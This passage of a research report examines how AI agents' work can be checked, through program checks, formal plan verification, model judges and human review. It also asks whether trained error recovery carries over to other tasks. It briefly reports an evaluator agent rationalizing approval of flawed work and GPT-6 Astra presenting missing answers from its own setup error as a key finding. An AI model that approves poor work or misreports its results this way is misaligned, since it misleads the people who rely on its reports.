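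A flag was also weak evidence that the final answer would be wrong. Without checks, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, but more than half of its answers contained a flagged violation. Even if every wrong answer was flagged, more than a quarter of the flagged answers must have been right. Some of these probably contained slips that the model later corrected. Other flags may have been false alarms, because the program ignores the problem's assumptions. For example, $\sqrt{x^2} = x$ is true in a problem about positive numbers but fails if the program tries a negative value.

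The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of being interrupted. *Self-Correction Bench* found that models fix more of their own errors after a word such as "But", so a better control would have interrupted the models just as often at random lines.

The checks helped most on problems that a model could already solve some of the time. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems the model solved in one to three of four other attempts. This makes sense because the checks catch slips such as a wrong sign, but can't catch a misread question, a poor strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise.

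The approach should also work for the market report if the agent writes its figures in a form that a program can check. A program can recompute "20% growth" only if the sentence also gives the underlying figures of $80 million and $100 million. It can check a citation by opening the cited page and searching for the quoted figure. Elimelech and colleagues compare this with chip design, where engineers add structures to a chip only to make it easier to test. They suggest training models to state intermediate claims in a checkable form even when the final answer doesn't need them.

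### Translating the work into a formal language

A formal language can extend such checks from single claims to a whole plan. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) translates an agent's plan into Lean. A model annotates each step with what must be true before it and what will be true afterwards. Lean then checks that earlier steps provide everything a later step needs, assuming that each step has its stated effect. In the market report, the step that converts figures to euros needs an exchange rate. If no earlier step obtains one, the plan fails the check before the agent starts work.

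Plans that passed this check did 14.8% better than plans that failed it on 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, and 9.1% better on 100 questions about AI papers. Plans that pass may be better written, so the comparison doesn't show that checking caused the difference. Revising verified plans after unsuccessful runs added another 7.5% on the software problems, but it also gave the agent another attempt.

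As with a formal proof, the check does not cover the translation into formal conditions. If the model translates "use the current exchange rate" as "an exchange rate exists", a plan that uses last year's rate will pass. One precaution, also used with generated tests, is to try the formal conditions on a few plans known to be good or bad. A model judge assesses conditions that are hard to formalise during the run, and these stay in ordinary language.

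### Model judges with written criteria

A program can't easily calculate whether a source is good enough, but a model may be able to judge it against a specific criterion. In *Outcomes*, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) demonstrate this with Anthropic's software on a task much like the charger company's. One agent writes a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging in the United States. A separate grader, which can't see the writer's reasoning, opens every cited page, searches for the quoted words and checks the brief against seven required topics. The writer then revises the brief using the grader's comments.

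The first draft discussed demand charges (an electricity cost) without giving a figure, and it cited a news article for a charging company's losses. The second draft cited a press release filed with the US financial regulator, but the criteria required an annual or quarterly report. The grader accepted the third draft, after 13 minutes in total.

Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders approve everything unless the criteria require evidence. A grader can confirm that a brief "covers demand charges" by glancing at a paragraph, but it has to find the price per kilowatt to confirm that the brief states one.

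Even so, the accepted brief fails two of its criteria. The quotation cited as evidence of the company's loss is only the heading of a financial table and doesn't state the loss. The brief was also supposed to use the company's most recent report, but it was written in May 2026 and used the accounts for 2024. A listed company should have published several newer reports by then. The grader confirmed that the quoted words were on the page and that the page came from the right kind of document, but it still approved a poor quotation and old figures.

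Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that this kind of grader raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop. In internal tests, success rose by 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on slides. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the separate grader and how much from the extra rounds of work.

In another article from Anthropic, an engineer applied the idea to web design, where there is no single right answer. The engineer had an evaluator agent score each page for coherence, originality, craft and usability instead of asking it whether the page was beautiful. When the engineer used a similar evaluator on whole applications, it at first identified real problems but then rationalized approving the work. The engineer had to compare its verdicts with their own and rewrite its instructions several times before the verdicts were reasonable.

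With a planner and this evaluator, the system built a video-game editor whose games could be played. A single agent built a version that didn't respond to the controls, but it cost less than a twentieth as much. One pair of runs can't show how much the evaluator contributed. The engineer also found that with a newer model, the evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the model already handled reliably.

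Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured judges of computer use more systematically in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They also built a judge for web tasks called the Universal Verifier. A model first writes criteria from the task alone, because a model that has seen the run tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the run. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the basket. The table compares judges' verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs.

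| Judge | False passes, internal set, % | False alarms, internal set, % | False passes, outside set, % | False alarms, outside set, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original model | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge, original model | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

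The developers apparently refined their prompts on the internal set of 140 runs, so the 106 runs labelled by outside reviewers are the fairer test. Giving the older judges a stronger model reduced their false passes but made them reject more correct runs. The Universal Verifier approves few wrong runs, but it rejects nearly a third of the correct ones.

At the rates measured on the outside set, three quarters of the verifier's rejections would be false alarms for an agent that gets 90% of its tasks right. The verifier is therefore better for selecting runs to trust than for deciding when a reliable agent should change its work.

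Judges' accuracy varies a good deal between settings. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people confirmed 475 of the 480 runs that a judge accepted and found only 25 full successes among the 480 it rejected. The judge in *ANCHOR* (2026) agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs, while the code reviewers in BOBA-Bench did little better than guessing. Anyone who plans to rely on a judge should first compare its verdicts with human ones on a sample of the same kind of work.

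### People and later results

Researchers usually test these judges against human reviews, but people also miss errors. Rosset and colleagues' outside reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, scoring 0.53–0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers think the reviewers had missed these failures at first, though some reviewers may have deferred to the verifier. The researchers also re-examined 30 runs from another benchmark that people had labelled successful, and judged 8 to be failures under their own guidelines.

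People find it even harder to agree on what went wrong. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators marked which types of error were present in recorded runs. They agreed with each other slightly less (0.55 out of 1) than a model agreed with them (0.61). Clear rules and relevant expertise probably help. Two finance professionals who reviewed the same 25 FinBalance records always agreed on whether a record was acceptable, although they gave the same overall rating only 80% of the time.

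A manager reading the market report would probably notice the page on home chargers at once. It is harder to notice that the report leaves out the wait for a grid connection, because the manager has to know that such waits exist.

The company can't check the forecast until a year later, when it can compare it with actual sales if the report gave a number, a date and a way to measure the outcome. The comparison can improve the next forecast, but it comes too late for the decision to enter the market. It is also a noisy signal, because a careless forecast can come true by luck and an unexpected change in the law can make a sound one wrong.

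### How much of the work can be checked

Some researchers are optimistic that most work can be broken into checkable parts. Elimelech and colleagues expect their approach to work wherever cheap tools can evaluate the claims in a text, including scientific and financial calculations. Nowicki and Bhat argue that people could write down most of their feedback on a draft before the agent starts. The market report partly supports this optimism, since checks could catch six of its eight errors before anyone at the company reads it.

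The case against this view is that people often can't specify in advance what will make work useful. If the agent fixed all six errors, the report would be accurate but would still omit the two-year wait for a grid connection, which might be the best reason not to enter the market. A judge could catch the omission if a criterion required the report to state the waiting time, but whoever wrote that criterion would already know what the company needed the agent to find out. A general criterion, such as covering whatever matters most to the decision, leaves the judge to decide what is relevant.

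The same limit applies to Nowicki and Bhat's brief. People chose its seven topics, and the criteria did not require the grader to check whether a more important one was missing. In the web design work, the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, even though scores generally improved over the rounds. The wording of the criteria also influenced the designs in unexpected ways. For example, the phrase "museum quality" made them look more alike.

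The optimists are probably right about how many errors checks can catch, but that number is a poor guide to how much those errors matter. None of these studies measured how much of a document's value depends on the parts that no check covers. That share is presumably small for a ledger and large for advice on entering a market.

Checks can still help with relevance indirectly, because a reviewer who doesn't have to verify sums and quotations has more time to look for what is missing. If the company orders a similar report for every country it considers, each omission a reviewer finds can also become a criterion for the next report.

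## Whether trained recovery carries over to other tasks

Writing checks for every kind of document takes time. A company would need fewer of them if an agent trained to recover from errors in code, where checks are easy to write, could also recover from errors in a market report. But "recovery" covers three abilities, and training can improve one without improving the others.

### Three abilities and how to test them

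Suppose again that an agent has reformatted a recipe and changed 200 g of butter to 800 g. Researchers could test for transfer by training one copy of a model to recover from coding errors and giving a second copy the same amount of coding practice without any recoveries. They would then give both copies the faulty recipe.

| Ability | Situation | Result that would show transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing an error after notice | The user says an amount is wrong, and the original recipe is available | The first copy corrects the butter more often and changes nothing else |
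| Seeking evidence unprompted | The original is in the same folder, but nobody mentions an error | The first copy compares the amounts in the two files more often before it finishes |
| Noticing an error without evidence | The original is gone, and nobody mentions an error | The first copy questions the 800 g more often, but not the correct amounts |

The condition about correct amounts rules out a model that has learned to treat everything as a possible error. Better recipes alone wouldn't show transfer of any of the three, because the first copy might just make fewer errors. This matters because, in the earlier document-editing results, models did best on Python files even though nothing ran the code.

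### Two training methods from 2024

Reinforcement learning on execution feedback (RLEF), developed at Meta, trained models to repair programs after a failed test. The model wrote a program for a competition problem and could revise it after receiving the results of a few public tests. The reward depended on whether the last version passed hidden tests, which encouraged the model to use the feedback well. The gains extended to other sets of short Python problems, but those also came with tests. Because the harness always supplied the test results, the model did not need to learn to look for evidence.

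In SCoRe, from Google DeepMind, the model answered a mathematics or coding problem, then was asked to look for mistakes and answer again, with no feedback on its first answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a model can earn the reward by giving a good first answer and repeating it. SCoRe's first stage therefore rewarded better second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's. Its second stage added a bonus for improving on the first answer. This comes closest to training a model to notice errors without evidence, although a second answer can also improve because the model solved the problem from scratch without finding its mistake.

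### Letting a stronger model finish the student's work

Luo and colleagues found that agents check nearly all of their solutions but miss many errors, and in the same September 2026 paper they tried to train better checking. Small models often learn from a stronger one by distillation, in which the stronger model (the teacher) completes whole tasks and the small model (the student) learns to imitate the recorded steps. But those records show a teacher checking its own solutions, which may contain different mistakes from the student's. Their alternative, student-conditioned verification distillation (SCVD), starts from the student's solution:

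1. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over in the same conversation and environment. An added instruction tells it to check the solution, repair any fault and check again.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the official grader, and they delete the added instruction from the record.
4. The student learns to imitate only the teacher's part. Its own earlier steps remain as context.

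Because of the deletion in step 3, the student sees careful checking follow a finished solution even though nobody asked for it.

The teacher was GLM-5.2, and the students were three Qwen3.5 models. Each student trained on about 7,500 runs of command-line tasks, and the researchers used the same tasks for ordinary distillation. They then tested the students on TerminalBench 2.1 (other command-line tasks) and SWE-bench Verified (GitHub issues, in a different harness). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

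| Benchmark and student | Before training | After ordinary distillation | After SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| TerminalBench, Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| TerminalBench, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-27B | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

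Ordinary distillation made all three students worse at GitHub issues, by 6 to 26 points. SCVD mostly avoided this loss, and two of the students improved slightly. On average, SCVD added 12.7 points on command-line tasks but only 1.4 on GitHub issues. The students had less room to improve on GitHub issues, but the results are still stronger evidence that SCVD does little harm to other tasks than that recovery carries over to them. SCVD may do less harm simply because it trains on only the last part of each run, whereas ordinary distillation teaches a complete way of working in one harness.

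SWE-bench Verified is also an imperfect test of transfer. Baker (2026), in *Passing tests are not enough*, notes that OpenAI considers the benchmark limited by contamination, meaning that models may have seen its tasks or solutions in training. If the original Qwen models had memorized some of the fixes, part of the drop in performance after ordinary distillation could come from forgetting those answers rather than losing a skill.

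To see where the gains on TerminalBench came from, Luo and colleagues split final accuracy into three parts:

$$\text{final} = \text{first solution correct} + \text{wrong made right} - \text{right made wrong}.$$

On average, SCVD raised the share of correct first solutions by 5.5 points and the net gain from later steps by 7.2 points. More than two fifths of the improvement therefore came from making fewer errors in first solutions. ExecCritic's training also improved first patches. The formula doesn't separate detecting more errors from repairing more of the detected ones.

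Longer reasoning may also explain some of the improvement. On tasks that all versions solved, the students wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text after SCVD as before. But ordinary distillation lengthened their text almost as much and helped less, so length can't explain all of the improvement.

The researchers also varied which model wrote the first solutions used to train the smallest student. The student solved 33.3% of tasks after training on continuations of its own solutions, and 29.2% after training on continuations of the teacher's. With first solutions from the two larger Qwen students, it solved 31.5% and 31.8%, although those results varied by 4 to 5 points between runs. Practicing on its own mistakes seems to help a student, but mistakes by related models may be nearly as useful.

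### Growing trees of failures and recoveries

Bu and colleagues trained computer-use agents on mistakes of this kind in May 2026. Practice at operating a desktop doesn't guarantee good recovery, since specialised computer-use models were poor at returning to an earlier state in the RETRACE tests. Their method, robustness-driven trajectory synthesis (RoTS), used three existing agents and 20,000 desktop tasks. For each task and agent, the system grew a tree of attempts:

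1. The agent attempts the task four times from the same starting state. Each screen is a point where the tree can branch.
2. A language model judges which attempts succeeded.
3. On a successful branch, the system picks a fragile screen, where the agent is likely to choose a wrong next action. It replays the branch up to that screen and lets the agent continue, in order to find new mistakes.
4. On a failed branch, a language model compares the attempt with neighbouring ones, picks the likely error and writes advice. The system restores the state after the error, and a recovery agent continues with the advice.
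5. The system repeats steps 3 and 4 for 32 rounds. Other models then remove incorrect steps and keep the correct ones, even from failed attempts.

In step 3, the system chooses the screen with the highest score

$$f = (1-r) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(V_p+1)}{V+1}}.$$

Here $r$ is the share of the agent's proposed next actions that a judge considers correct, so $1-r$ is high where the agent often goes wrong. $V$ is the number of times the system has branched from this screen, $V_p$ is the same count for the previous screen, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term, which favours rarely tried screens so that the system doesn't keep exploring the same weak point.

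Language models made all of these judgements, which matched people's about 90% of the time. RoTS therefore shows that developers can train recovery without writing a test for every task, although the trained agent may also learn behaviour that the judges wrongly approve.

The final training set had 800,000 steps, of which 80,000 showed an agent reflecting on an error. After this training, RoTS-32B solved 47.4% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 3.9% for the Qwen2.5-VL model it was built on. Most of this gain must come from general practice at using a computer. A smaller experiment by Bu and colleagues better isolates the effect of the reflections. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps from different sources and tested whether it noticed errors and completed tasks after them.

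| Training steps | Errors noticed, % | Tasks completed after an error, % | OSWorld tasks solved, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations without reflection | 15.6 | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| The same, with 10% human reflections | 17.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| The same, with 10% RoTS reflections | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| RoTS only, including 10% reflections | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 |

Adding examples of people correcting their own mistakes raised the share of errors the agent noticed by only 1.6 points, while adding the same number of corrections from RoTS raised it by 11. Agents make different mistakes from people, so this suggests that recovery depends partly on having seen similar errors. But the two sets of corrections also came from different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

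More reflection wasn't always better. When Bu and colleagues raised the share of reflections in the RoTS training data to 30%, the model solved only 14.8% of OSWorld tasks, fewer than with no reflections. Even the finished RoTS models sometimes reflected too much and wasted their limited steps. Repeatedly doubting correct work hurts an agent much as false alarms from a bad check would.

RoTS improved recovery on new tasks, since the training and test tasks didn't overlap. But both sets ran on the same basic desktop systems, so the result doesn't show that the agent would recover better at a different kind of work. The agent also had a screenshot of the damaged state, so it had to recognise visible evidence, which is easier than noticing an error that leaves no trace.

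### Comparing checkable work with messier work

The recipe experiment would isolate the effect of training. The main comparisons of agents across kinds of work instead test finished models on tasks that also differ in how people grade them, how long they take and whether similar tasks appeared in training. The effect of any of these differences can be mistaken for a failure to transfer.

Different grading methods alone can produce a large gap in measured performance. METR's *Research Update* (2025) graded the same work in two ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests. METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. The four each needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work. If researchers had graded code by tests and documents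 by this kind of review, they might have concluded that the agent was much worse at documents, even though stricter grading could explain the whole difference.

METR found problems with formatting, linting or types in 11 of the 15 submissions, and a linter or type checker would have exposed many of them. Either the agent didn't run those tools or it didn't act on their output. So even within programming, an agent can handle a failed function well but neglect evidence about other parts of the job. The sample is tiny, though, and these projects have unusually high standards.

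Training data can distort a comparison in two ways. Training with automatic rewards may have favoured tasks that programs can score, as it may have favoured Python in the document-editing tests. METR also raises this possibility. Models may also have seen a public benchmark's tasks during training. The company Mercor extended GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, and five models scored 13 to 27 points lower on the extension than on the public benchmark. Fable 5 had the lowest public score of the five but the highest score on the extension. Familiarity with the public tasks would explain these results, but the new tasks might also be harder or different.

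Task length is the usual scale for comparing agents across fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended its estimates of agents' time horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, to other fields. The time horizon was 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, science questions and contest mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen, even though scripts grade those tasks automatically. Automatic grading therefore doesn't guarantee good performance. One explanation is inaccurate clicking, to which the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined.

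Computer use has since improved a great deal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark. This shows that a field can lag far behind and then catch up. It doesn't show that coding skill caused the improvement, because developers can train on computer use directly.

These comparisons are also rough. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Two tasks of equal length can also require very different background knowledge. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human times are closer to those of a new hire or outside contractor than to those of an experienced employee. An agent that matches a contractor on an eight-hour task may still struggle with a shorter one that depends on years of experience at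 the company.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoided some of these problems by testing agents on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles, that six models attempted in October 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples.

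*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the November follow-up, reports that none of six models met the employee standard. A standard of this kind is demanding because an agent that meets each of a task's ten criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, meets all ten only about 60% of the time. Agents can therefore improve a lot before they pass. They already pass one task. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and Epoch has removed that task from the test.

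In the October test, GPT-6 Astra misread visible evidence of its own mistake when nobody told it what the evidence meant. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. An agent will usually suspect a bug when a program returns nothing, but an empty answer in an experiment can be either a result or a fault in the setup. Astra could have found out which by repeating a few of the empty runs with a larger budget, but it would first have had to doubt its own setup.

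Agents are improving quickly on another test that people grade. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent completes a freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a video, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result has risen from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Fable 5. The newer agents had better harnesses too, so better models don't account for all of the increase. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that even benchmarks like this use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks, so they leave out some of what makes real jobs messy.

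### Optimistic and sceptical readings

The optimistic reading is that practice with code teaches an agent a general routine of comparing the result with what it expected, finding the cause of any difference, and trying again. The agent could then recover in any field where it can get evidence, and it would still improve at messier work, but later. The rapid progress in computer use and freelance projects fits this reading. METR also saw its agent make partial progress on documentation and code quality, and suggests that model judges might supply rewards where tests can't. RoTS successfully used model judges this way for desktop tasks.

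This progress shows that performance on messier tasks can improve, but not that recovery transfers. All of it could have come from direct training on similar work, or from models that make fewer errors to begin with.

A sceptical view is that models learn to handle only the errors and checks that appear in their training tasks. This view predicts that SCVD's gains would mostly stay in command-line work and that corrections of human mistakes would do little for agents, and both predictions held. Progress is uneven even between fields where work is easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but scored below Fable 5.1 on software.

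An important weakness of the sceptical evidence is that SCVD and RoTS both trained fairly small models to imitate recorded steps. Leading developers train much larger models and also use reinforcement learning, perhaps on far more varied tasks, which may produce a more general skill. The loss after ordinary distillation shows that one kind of training can teach a narrow skill, but not that all training on checkable tasks does.

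The claim that trained recovery carries over to other tasks is most convincing for repairing errors an agent has been told about. In RefineBench, models improved their answers a lot across 11 fields once they were told which requirements they had missed. This shows that the ability is broad, but not that training on code produced it. The ability to seek evidence probably carries over in part. An agent may keep the habit of checking in a new field, but it also has to know which check would expose a mistake there, and Astra's pilot experiment shows how a strong model can miss one.

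There is little reason yet to expect that trained recovery will make agents much better at noticing errors on other tasks when they have no external evidence. RLEF, SCVD and RoTS all gave the agent test results, a terminal or a screen. SCoRe withheld such help, but only on mathematics and code, where a careful reader can often find a mistake in the work itself. It would be much harder for an agent to notice that 800 g of butter in a recipe is a mistake without the original to compare it with.
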